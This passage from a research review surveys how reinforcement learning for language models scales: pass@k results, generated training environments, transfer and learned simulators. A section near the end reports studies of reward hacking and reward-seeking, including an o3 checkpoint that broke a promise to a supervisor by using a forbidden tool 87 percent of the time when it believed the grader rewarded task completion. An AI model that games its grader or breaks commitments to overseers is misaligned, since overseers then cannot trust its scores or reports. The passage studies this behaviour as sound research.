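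The longest extrapolation comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing agents from scratch, without a pretrained language model. They rated the agents on the Elo scale, best known from chess, by comparing their scores on the same game levels. They fitted a log-linear law and extended it to 100 times the largest compute budget used in the fit. At 10 times that budget, the predictions missed by about 6 percentage points of win rate, too high in one game and too low in the other. At 100 times, they were about 11 points too high in both.

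In Craftax, the harder game, agents set up according to the scaling laws gained about 120 rating points from the last tenfold increase in compute, compared with the 224 implied by the fitted slope. This could be the start of a plateau, but one such increase isn't enough to establish that. An earlier part of the Craftax curve was also irregular. The agents learned to enter a dungeon but stopped fighting enemies, which they had already learned to do, and for a while a smaller model did better than a larger one. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law covers every environment.

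Ghosh and colleagues tested their theory of GRPO on three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using grade-school maths problems. The theory predicts that training scores rise slowly at first, then rapidly, and then plateau. The start is slow because each update carries momentum from earlier ones and the rollouts come from a slightly outdated copy of the model. The predicted curve fitted the training scores well.

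Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 4 to 16 left the plateau and the average path roughly unchanged and mainly reduced the noise. Khatri and colleagues had similarly found that trading problems for rollouts within a batch made little difference. So a company can use several times more compute on the same problems and get only a smoother curve. The extra rollouts may still have had a benefit that the theory doesn't explain. With 4 per problem, two of the three models improved more slowly on held-out problems than on the training set, and with 16 the gap narrowed.

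### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Companies can also improve a reasoning model's answers by letting it think for longer. This uses more inference compute, the compute spent running a model after training. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares this approach with adding compute to reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published.

The o1 launch included two charts of scores on AIME, an American maths competition. In one, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent. In the other, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Both lines are roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, but the RL line is about half as steep. At that slope, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. In a later chart covering o1 and o3,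 a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26 to 88 percent, which fits this estimate.

Ord then pointed out that scaling up RL at first added little to total training compute because RL used so little of it. If RL begins at 1 percent of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9 percent to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before further RL scaling required large increases in total compute.

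He also estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match the jump between successive GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Earlier studies had equated that jump with roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. Doubling the number of tenfold steps, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in RL compute.

The charts support the narrow claim about slopes on one maths exam, for one company's models, over two to four tenfold increases in compute. They support the millionfold figure much less well, because it combines two rough exchange rates and extrapolates both. OpenAI published no training curves for other tests, so Ord compared how many tokens different models needed to reach the same score, but those models may have differed in more than their RL.

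One reader of the essay objected that RL and longer thinking aren't substitutes, because RL raises the level at which more thinking stops helping. If so, a model without RL training couldn't catch up however long it thought. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking useful, and considers this its main benefit, but he pointed out that the company then has to pay for the longer thinking every time someone uses the model. The reader replied that customers would pay more for a model that could finish longer and more valuable tasks. Ord thought this plausible for some businesses but not for ordinary consumers.

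Another reader questioned Ord's explanation, which linked the poor returns to how little information RL gets from each rollout. If this inefficiency were constant, it would shift the curve sideways without flattening it, so it must grow during training. Longer rollouts could explain the growth. If their length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of the steps, and a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. The same reader expected the slope to improve once companies expanded their tasks along with their compute, since early on it had been easier to add chips than good tasks. On this view, the charts partly show the effect of reusing too few tasks, a problem the full training loop is supposed to solve.

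That reader guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord estimated three times as many. On the reader's guess, a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, rather than a million times as much. If RL compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the smaller increases would take about 8 to 10 years and Ord's would take 15. If it grew only as fast as chips improve, at 49 percent a year, the smaller increases would take about 17 to 23 years and Ord's about 35. At the faster rate, two decades of growth in compute alone would produce roughly one such jump on Ord's estimate and two or more on the reader's, before counting better methods and new tasks.

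### Does RL add abilities?

A model that passes a hard problem 2 percent of the time will usually fail it. But if it gets 128 attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of passing at least once. Researchers use this fact to look for abilities that a single attempt would miss. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance of at least one success is

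1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems in a test.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on maths, coding and visual reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the RL models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and overtook them. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before RL than after. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

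RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first in 50 percent of attempts and the second in 2 percent. RL then raises the first rate to 95 percent and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 26 to 47.5 percent because the model is more reliable on the first problem, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent because it no longer solves the second.

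Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods they studied made existing reasoning more reliable without adding new kinds. To check that the original models weren't just guessing, they looked at 25 hard grade-school problems that one model had solved, and found that it had used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them. In contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on R1's worked solutions, solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts they tested. They left open whether much longer RL training would do the same.

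Liu and colleagues tested longer training in the ProRL experiment. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, and reported solution strategies beyond those of the original model. The result is evidence against a universal limit, but the experiment also used varied tasks and several stabilising techniques, so it doesn't show that the extra compute was responsible. Khatri and colleagues trained for 3.5 times as many steps, but they tracked average pass rates, which can't settle whether longer training produces new strategies.

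The 2026 results support parts of both positions. Cheng and colleagues most often found the same pattern as Yue's team, with pass@1 rising and pass@1024 falling. But on a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, RL on maths problems raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. On a set of competitive programming problems, training on maths alone and on maths plus code moved pass@1024 in opposite directions.

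They also compared the methods that the models used in 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. After RL, the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one coding question, the original model compared every pair of positions in every attempt, while the trained model usually used binary search, which is much faster. Sixteen attempts can easily miss a rare method, so RL may have made these methods more common without creating them.

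In chess, researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move, so they can see in more detail what RL changes. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human games, trained them on worked examples of chess puzzles, and then applied RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. These effects partly cancelled out, and pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models.

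Pass@k can't settle the argument alone, because the result depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a right answer. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats pass rates over many attempts as a useful but imperfect measure of what a model can do. Cheng and colleagues also cite work in which grading the reasoning as well as the final answer changed the comparison.

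The distinction between reliability and ability matters less for long tasks. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right half the time finishes about one project in 1,000. If RL raises its reliability to 95 percent per step, it finishes about 60 percent of projects. RL would have taught the model no new steps, but a customer would see a model that could now do the job. The training loop could produce large gains this way, but it couldn't teach a step that the model never gets right. For that, the company would need new data, a better teacher or a stronger pretrained model.

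### What the pretrained model allows

Shen and colleagues used chess to measure how much the results of RL depend on the starting model. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters and tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining also scored higher after RL, and this relationship became tighter as RL compute grew. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same pattern appeared when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on maths.

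Starting RL early on a weak model was therefore a poor use of compute. But the best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget, rising from 5 to 32 percent for the smallest model in the comparison. Extra pretraining was often better for increasing pass@16, while RL was better for increasing pass@1. If this holds for frontier models, a company has to keep improving its pretrained model as well as its RL.

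Evidence from released models is broader but less controlled. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered results for about 7,000 models on six tests. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceeded after post-training, which includes RL and other fine-tuning. They checked whether this limit, when fitted to older models, held for newer ones. It did on four of the six tests, with errors of no more than about 2 percentage points, but newer models kept exceeding it on hard maths problems.

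The contrast is clearest at a fixed model size. Between the start and end of the data, the estimated limit for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3 to 94 percent on hard maths problems, but only from 15 to 52 percent on a test of broad professional and academic knowledge, where larger models stayed ahead. The maths gains can't all be attributed to better post-training, because developers also pretrained later models of the same size on more data. Among newly released models, the maths limit rose mainly for those pretrained with a lot of compute.

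These limits reflect what developers had achieved, and Zhang and colleagues note that a new method could raise them. Still, they suggest that several years of varied post-training did little to make up for a small pretraining budget on knowledge-heavy work. The main exception was maths, where grading is easy and companies have concentrated their RL. A loop meant to cover most human work would need to repeat the gains seen in maths across many fields, or developers would need to keep paying for larger pretraining runs.

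### From weeks to decades

At 2.5-fold growth a year, compute doubles in about nine months. The language-model forecasts by Khatri's and Cheng's teams covered roughly one doubling or a little more, or about a year of growth. The extrapolation in games covered a hundredfold increase, equivalent to five years of growth, and was already too optimistic at that point.

Short runs are much better suited to decisions within a single round of the loop. A company can train on a new set of tasks for a few thousand GPU-hours, fit a curve, and decide whether the gain from more training is worth the cost. It can also find out whether a plateau comes from a faulty recipe or a weak starting model before it pays for more tasks. Avoiding wasted runs would make later rounds cheaper, which supports the fourth premise of the long-run claim.

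But a single curve can't show how the compute needed for further gains changes from one round of training to the next. To measure that, researchers would have to train a model until it neared its ceiling, train it on a new set of harder tasks, and compare the second gain with the first, both in size and in the compute required. They would have to repeat this several times, starting some rounds from a newly pretrained model. Khatri's, Cheng's and Shen's teams did not run that experiment.

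## Experiments that add more and more varied tasks

Once a model nears its ceiling on one set of tasks, the company needs a new set. At Mechanize an engineer spends about a week on each task, so several research groups have had language models write the tasks instead. Their experiments bear on whether new tasks keep producing gains and whether those gains reach work outside the training set, both of which the long-run claim requires.

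### How models write training tasks

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes command-line tasks, such as analysing logs or querying a database, without human help. A language model receives a random combination of category, complexity and scenario, then writes a request and a private note of the exact file contents and results that a correct solution should produce. Next it writes instructions for building a container, which acts as a small isolated computer, along with tests of the starting state. If the container fails to build or fails those tests, the model receives the error and tries again, for up to three rounds. The model then writes the grader, and the pipeline confirms that an untouched container fails it. Finally, OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the pipeline discards any task that o3 never solves.

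That last filter discards about half of the candidates and leaves 3,255 tasks. It removes broken tasks, but also every task too hard for o3. Of the remaining tasks, o3 solved roughly half on all 16 attempts. Gandhi and colleagues expect this limit on difficulty to rise as stronger models appear. A small laboratory can use a stronger model than its own to filter tasks, but a company at the frontier has no such model and needs another way to know that a task is solvable.

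One way to add tasks is to start from problems with known solutions. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses programming-contest problems, for which correct programs already exist. Those programs can compute the answer to a new instance of a problem, even one larger than any model has solved. In one example, the model gets a list of numbers and must find the largest total it can reach by flipping the signs of a stretch at the start and a stretch at the end. The list can range from one number to more than 300.

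To turn a contest problem into an environment, a language model identifies what sets the problem's size, such as the length of the list. The pipeline keeps only problems with a single correct answer. The model then writes a program that generates random inputs of any chosen size. Several known solutions have to agree on the answers, which exposes malformed inputs. Inputs of the same size also have to give different answers, since otherwise a model could score well by guessing the most common answer. This produced 2,739 environments from 4,973 problems. That count isn't comparable with the 3,255 terminal tasks, because each environment can generate endless instances, while each terminal task is a single task.

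During training, a controller adjusts the difficulty d of each template:

d(next) = d + β × (pass rate − target)

The constant β sets how fast the difficulty d changes, and d stays between zero and the template's maximum. If the target is 50 percent and the model passes six of eight attempts, d rises by 0.25β. The model works on 64 templates at a time. When a template's difficulty stops rising over ten steps, the system replaces it with another and returns it to the pool, in case the model can make progress on it later.

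Later pipelines automate more of the choice of which environments to build. *SETA* (2026) converts material from many sources into terminal environments, then derives new ones from them while controlling difficulty and variety. Its released collection has more than 4,500 environments. *TRACE*, a Stanford project, automates a part of the process that an engineer does at Mechanize. It compares an agent's successful and failed rollouts to identify which skill the agent lacks, then generates an environment that exercises that skill.

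### Gains inside and outside the training set

Gandhi and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on held-out tasks from their own pipeline, on a separate collection that includes general software engineering, and on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of difficult, human-written terminal tasks.

| Model | Pipeline's own held-out tasks | Separate collection | TerminalBench 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
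| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 → 18.2% | 0.0 → 1.0% | 0.0 → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 → 53.3% | 3.9 → 8.5% | 2.2 → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, already trained on worked examples | 42.6 → 59.0% | 9.7 → 10.2% | 1.1 → 6.7% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 43 percentage points on the pipeline's own tasks but only about 1 point on TerminalBench, which is roughly one more of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model gained only 16 points on the pipeline's tasks, but its odds of success on TerminalBench rose about sixfold, though only from about one task to six. It had first been trained to imitate 15,000 rollouts from a stronger model, which suggests that transfer depends heavily on what a model can do before RL.

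The remaining failures give some idea of what didn't transfer. In 39 percent of them the model kept repeating the same commands, and in 26 percent it ran out of turns (in some it did both). It had trained with a limit of 16 turns, while the test allowed 64. It solved none of the problems in mathematics or machine learning, which the generated tasks may have covered poorly. Gandhi and colleagues also admit that their tasks look more like programming puzzles than the vague requests people make of an assistant.

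SCALER's gains on outside tests were much larger. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on five such tests, three of them in maths, from 35.9 to 54.3 percent. On the training templates, progress showed up as harder problems, because the controller holds the pass rate near its target. But Xu and colleagues also trained the same model on 7,500 ordinary maths problems with a comparable budget, and its average reached 52.0 percent, so SCALER's automatically built tasks added only about 2 points. The starting model had no post-training, so part of the gain in both runs probably came from learning to work through a question in an orderly way, which almost any RL would teach.

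SCALER's clearer advantage was that the model's average score kept rising for more than 1,000 training steps, while the runs on fixed datasets levelled off earlier. Removing either the difficulty controller or the swapping of templates made the results worse.

### Harder versions and different kinds

A task template can produce harder problems without teaching a model anything different. A list of 300 numbers requires more care than a list of ten, but the same method solves both, and a model is likely to make the same kinds of mistakes. Once it has mastered the method, longer lists mostly train it to keep applying that method accurately over more steps. Finding routes through a network, by contrast, requires a different method.

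Harder versions of a task are still useful. *Select and Improve* (2026) separates two effects of RL: choosing the right strategy for a problem and carrying it out better. When models had already learned to reason both forwards and backwards, training on problems of familiar difficulty only improved their choice between the two strategies. Training on longer problems, of six to nine steps, also improved how well they carried the strategies out. Models that knew only one strategy gained nothing from problems of familiar difficulty, because they had no choice to improve. So a company needs harder tasks to make a skill dependable and more varied tasks to add skills, and spending on one is a poor substitute for spending on the other.

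Xu and colleagues tested variety by training on 8, 64, 512 or all 2,739 templates with the same training budget. Both model sizes did better on the outside tests with more templates. Going from 8 templates to 2,739 added a little over 2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and about 6 for a smaller one. That is a 340-fold increase in templates, so the larger model gained roughly 1 point for each tenfold increase. Training on just 8 templates had already produced most of its improvement. All the templates came from programming contests, so even the largest set covered a fairly narrow field.

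Gains also flatten as developers add more environments for agents that use software tools. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026) reviews about a dozen such systems. In one, Agent-World, the average score across four domains roughly doubled as the number of environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off. AgentWorldModel, which generated 1,000 database-backed environments, also had diminishing returns. Zhang concludes that beyond some point, which tasks a company adds matters more than how many.

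The choice of tasks therefore matters, and difficulty is a poor guide to it. In SWE-smith, another system Zhang reviews, a task's difficulty rating predicted whether a model could solve it but not how much the model learned from it. GenEnv trains the model that writes the tasks, rewarding it for tasks that the agent solves about half the time. In Agent-World, after every round, an agent ranks the environments where the model did worst and writes guidelines for new tasks, and training resumes on those tasks. Scores rose with each round, which is the nearest thing here to a direct test of the training loop. But Zhang notes that systems of this type have mostly run for only a couple of rounds, too few to tell whether the fifth or the twentieth would take more resources.

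### The case for thousands of environments

Before GPT-3, developers fine-tuned a separate language model for each job. GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could pick up many jobs from a few examples in its prompt. In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues predicted that RL across thousands of environments would have the same effect. To get enough tasks, they proposed "replication training", in which a model has to rebuild an existing program from a detailed specification and a grader checks whether the copy behaves identically to the original. Rebuilding 10,000 lines of encryption software requires a model to follow instructions exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep working through a task that would take a person a month. Those habits might be useful well beyond encryption.

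Ashvin Nair, formerly of OpenAI, has said to the contrary that RL generalises poorly beyond its training distribution. His view carries some weight because people inside the laboratories see unpublished experiments, though nobody outside can check it. It is partly consistent with the Mechanize essay, since Barnett and colleagues also said that RL on a few narrow environments produces brittle models. The dispute is over whether training on enough varied environments fixes the brittleness.

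The 2026 experiments suggest that thousands of environments are not enough by themselves to solve the problem quickly. Training on 3,255 terminal tasks produced only a handful of extra successes on TerminalBench, and SCALER's curve did not steepen between 8 templates and 2,739. The experiments also conflict with Nair's view if it is meant to hold without exception, since models trained only on maths also improved on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

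But none of these experiments came near the scale in the prediction. Even if each terminal task would take a person a full hour, all 3,255 would take about four and a half months of round-the-clock work, less than 1/25,000 of the 10,000 years that Barnett and colleagues called for. The models were also tiny by frontier standards. And the tests measured how well a model did a task straight away, whereas the prediction was about how fast it would adapt to an unfamiliar one. The hypothesis no longer holds in its most convenient form, in which a few thousand cheap environments are enough, but no one has publicly tested the expensive form.

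*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* asks whether spending a trillion dollars on environments, instead of billions, would produce a general, human-like intelligence. Patel doubts it, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that models may get worse when they serve users at longer context lengths than they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over well to long ones, though he allows that he may be reading too much into it. The terminal agents that trained with 16 turns and then got stuck or ran out of turns on a longer test are consistent with his suspicion, but small models get stuck for other reasons too.

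### Leaving one skill out of training

A company could run a rough test of transfer on a frontier model by leaving one skill's material out of training and measuring how much of the skill the model still learns. In a hypothetical case, a company leaves out cyberattack material to limit misuse. The new model scores 80 percent on a hacking test, a version trained with the material scores 90, and the previous model scored 30. Leaving out the material reduced the 60-point improvement over the previous model by only 10 points.

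The most obvious interpretation would be that most hacking ability comes from general skill at programming and at working through long problems, and so needs little training of its own. That would support the fourth premise of the long-run claim, since a company would get some skills with little additional training. It would also make it harder to keep a dangerous skill out of a model by leaving out training on that skill.

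This reading would have several confounds. Two generations of a model differ in much more than their RL, so better pretraining could account for much of the rise from 30 to 80 percent. A filter for cyberattack material would also miss some of it, and defensive security, bug reports and ordinary debugging teach many of the same things. Scores near the top of a test also understate losses. In the example, the score falls only from 90 to 80 percent, but the share of failed tasks doubles. Hacking is also closely related to programming, the skill that companies train hardest, and if a model hacks well because it programs well, that is little evidence that it would negotiate well. Such a result would suggest strong transfer between related skills, from some mixture of pretraining and RL, but it wouldn't show how much each contributed.

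### Work that nobody can repeat

For more distant skills, Patel argues that the obstacle is often the difficulty of repeating a task many times. His main example is computer use, which means working by clicking and typing in ordinary applications. It is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item or submitted a tax return, yet he found that progress in computer use was much slower than in coding. A thousand copies of a model can each try to build the same missing feature in an identical container, but a thousand agents can't try the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon will detect and block them.

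Patel gives other possible causes too. Models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video fills about a million tokens of context. These other possible causes make computer use an unclear test of his argument. A clearer test is whether models improve when someone supplies the missing repetition. Patel expects rapid progress once coding models can build faithful copies of applications such as Slack and Gmail, and he points out that building the copies is also good coding practice.

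There are signs that the copying, which Patel called labour-intensive, now takes less labour. Zhang reports that more than 85 percent of AgentWorldModel's environments built successfully on the first try, with an average of about 1.1 attempts. Each environment keeps its records in a database that the system can reset and inspect, as in Microsoft's *Echoverse* project. These environments are simpler than the ones Patel has in mind, since agents typically act in them through written commands instead of a screen, and nothing changes while the agent is thinking. Still, if computer use improves quickly as the copies get better, that will support Patel's diagnosis, but he will lose his best example of a slow field.

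His hard cases are building a business, winning in court, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. An attempt at any of these changes the world, so nobody can reset it and try again with one action changed, which is how RL normally identifies which action mattered. In RL based on group averages, a lawsuit that happens once is a group of one, so its advantage is always zero. Other RL methods estimate the expected result separately and can learn something from a single case, but that estimate would need to be good.

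Patel concludes that models must learn from far less experience to master such work, unless general skills carry over to it. He imagines dropping a model with endless RL training into Texas in 1948, where it would have to give Lyndon Johnson better advice about winning a Senate seat than Johnson could come up with himself. But parts of these jobs can be repeated. A company can build thousands of tasks that involve drafting contracts or finding precedents, and a model might become very useful to lawyers without ever learning from the outcome of a trial. The argument therefore implies that the training loop cannot reach some parts of a job, but it rules out few occupations entirely. It most challenges the version of the long-run claim in which the gains eventually reach most human work.

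### Learning what the grader wants

Adding environments also adds graders, and a model can learn about the graders as well as the work. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking is a behavior, while reward-seeking is a way of choosing behavior, in which the model works out what would score well and acts on that. A reward-seeking model may refuse to cheat and do the work properly because it expects the grader to notice cheating, but that reason disappears when nobody is grading.

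Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure the second tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One set describes a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The other set reverses the preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model is following the grader over the user. They use training instead of simply stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and behave accordingly.

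The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from one RL run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favored the grader more, whether it conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, including the one closest to everyday programming.

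The starkest result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could finish only by using that tool. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. What the model had learned about its grader thus changed the rate of broken promises by 78 percentage points late in training, compared with 16 early on.

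One run of one model can't show that the effect is general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) made the first attempt to replicate it elsewhere, using Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and found no such effect. The two models differ in size, in tasks and presumably in the amount of RL, any of which might explain the discrepancy. Højmark and colleagues have a second line of evidence, from two other open models. Versions of these models that had learned to cheat on tests also became more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences in coding style, which had nothing to do with cheating. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

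*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety in the training makes reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at first. One might expect variety to have the opposite effect, since a trick that fools one grader will fail with another. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, offers a way to test such arguments: a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during RL.

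A simplified calculation shows why variety might favour reward-seeking. Suppose a company runs 100,000 rollouts, spread evenly over its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can help in 10,000 rollouts if there are 10 environments, but in only 10 rollouts if there are 10,000. The habit of asking what the grader probably checks helps in nearly all 100,000 rollouts either way, so variety increases its advantage over narrower tricks.

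The same calculation also favours checking one's work and recovering from mistakes, which is the best argument for the Mechanize hypothesis. Training on varied tasks reinforces any strategy that scores well across them, honest or not. It can separate pleasing the grader from doing the job only on tasks where the two earn different scores, and a grader that could reliably recognise those cases wouldn't be flawed. This also casts some doubt on the transfer results. A model that has become good at guessing what tests check will do better on unfamiliar benchmarks too, since those also have tests, but a customer would gain less than the scores suggest. If the tendency to guess what tests check grows with every round of the loop, it would weaken the third premise of the long-run claim, that training improves real work as well as scores.

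Companies can respond by rewarding the traits they want across many settings. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that trained a model on realistic situations calling for truthfulness, openness to correction and similar qualities. After 100 steps of RL, a 20-billion-parameter open model also improved on subjects outside the training set and on separate tests of alignment. The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their generated scenarios weren't good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

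## Experiments with simulation, reused data and distillation

Generating more tasks doesn't help much where real experience is scarce, as it is with customer conversations. There, a company has to get more out of each record it already has by training on old rollouts again, building a simulator from them, or having the model study them for lessons.

### Training on old rollouts

Every update changes the model, so rollouts soon stop reflecting its current behavior. Suppose a coding model used translation files in 10 percent of its old rollouts and hardcoded phrases in the rest, but now uses translation files half the time. Treating the old rollouts as current during an update would greatly overstate how often the model now hardcodes phrases.

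The standard correction multiplies each action's contribution by a ratio:

w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Here π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the current and old versions give to action a in situation s. Using translation files gets a weight of 5 and hardcoding gets about 0.56, so each again makes up half of the weighted data.

The correction is right on average but can be very noisy, because the exact ratio for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the new model is just 1 percent more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000, and that rollout outweighs the rest of the batch. Common RL algorithms therefore apply a separate ratio to each token and clip it, so a rollout stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has changed by a set amount. Clipping keeps training stable but limits how much a model can learn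 from an old rollout.

A comparison in Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, suggests that training on slightly old rollouts does little harm. They ran two versions of GRPO on four science subjects and a tool-use task. One version made a single update from each batch of rollouts, while the other made four, so its last update used rollouts from a model three updates old. With Qwen3-8B, the single-update version was about 1 point ahead on average after an hour, but the four-update version was 7 points ahead after five hours. With a smaller Olmo model, the four-update version went from 7 points behind to 2 ahead. The two versions also differed in other settings, and three updates is a very mild test of staleness.

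Repeating a task is safer than repeating a rollout, since the model makes fresh attempts each time. Khatri and colleagues' longest run kept improving after several passes through its training problems, while the SCALER runs on fixed datasets levelled off early. Repeating a task stops working once the model passes every attempt at it. Neither experiment varied only the number of repeats, so we can't tell from them how many times a company can usefully repeat one task.

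As a model changes, its old rollouts stop reflecting how it behaves. But they also record how the environment responded, such as which page appeared after a click, and that information remains accurate until someone changes the website. Old rollouts are therefore good material for building a simulator.

### Language models as simulators

Game-playing systems were the first to use learned simulators. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the example of EfficientZero, which would probably beat a novice human at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had two hours to practise. EfficientZero used extra computation to make up for its limited real experience, playing through dozens of simulated games for every step in the real game.

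Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, did something similar for language models with DreamGym. They collected recorded sessions from public benchmarks and had a language model explain why each action led to the next page. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these records to predict the result of an agent's action and whether the task has succeeded. The agent practises on this model instead of the real website. The model looks up similar recorded steps before it responds, and it also writes new variations on tasks that the agent passes about half the time.

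They compared this with GRPO in the real environments, using three small models. The average pass rates were:

| Benchmark | 80,000 real steps | Simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| WebArena (realistic websites) | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

Simulated practice followed by 5,000 real steps did better than 80,000 real steps. That is a sixteenfold reduction if we ignore the recorded steps used to train the simulator. If the simulator needed 20,000 of those, the reduction would be about threefold. The WebArena result is also weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest. They write of success rates above 30 percent, but every rate in their table is below 15 percent.

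The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used far more data, training a general simulator on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phone apps and other environments. The team recycled some of these from rollouts it had accumulated while developing earlier models.

An agent trained on simulated searches scored 50.3 on a test of gathering information from the real web, up from 34.0. Training with a live search engine gave 45.6, though the comparison covers only the first 60 training steps. Training in simulation worked better partly because the team had the simulator return search results that hinted at answers without giving them, so the agent learned to open the pages and read them. All the facts in the simulation were also invented, which stopped the agent from answering from memory.

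Simulation did little without detailed instructions that described the hidden state of a real system, taken from recorded sessions, and specified which errors to introduce. On one test of using office software and other tools, simulated training raised the score from 32.4 to 36.1 percent with these instructions, but lowered it to 31.5 percent without them. The quality of the simulator also mattered. Training in 4,000 simulated environments, expanded from a small pool of real sessions, raised the score on one test of everyday computer work from 47.9 to 55.0. The score didn't change when a general-purpose model was used as the simulator.

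Most of the real data in this approach is used to build the simulator. Adding a new kind of task then takes only a few real examples. If that holds widely, it supports the fourth premise of the long-run claim, that each round lowers the cost of the next. The simulator may not need to predict the real environment accurately. Training on invented search results produced one of the team's largest gains, even though search results are the hardest thing for these simulators to predict because web content keeps changing.

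### What simulator errors cost

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on WebShop, once in a public simulator and once in the real benchmark. After 120 updates, the simulator-trained agent passed 51.5 percent of the test tasks, while the agent trained in the real benchmark passed 65.0 percent. The gap narrowed to 7 points after 150 updates. Chen's team found almost no gap on the same benchmark, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the simulator and how training uses it.

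Most of the errors were false successes, purchases that the simulator accepted but the real shop rejected. As the agent trained, it found more actions that worked only in the simulator. False successes rose from 37 per 1,024 rollouts after 30 updates to 131 after 75, while false failures stayed at around 10.

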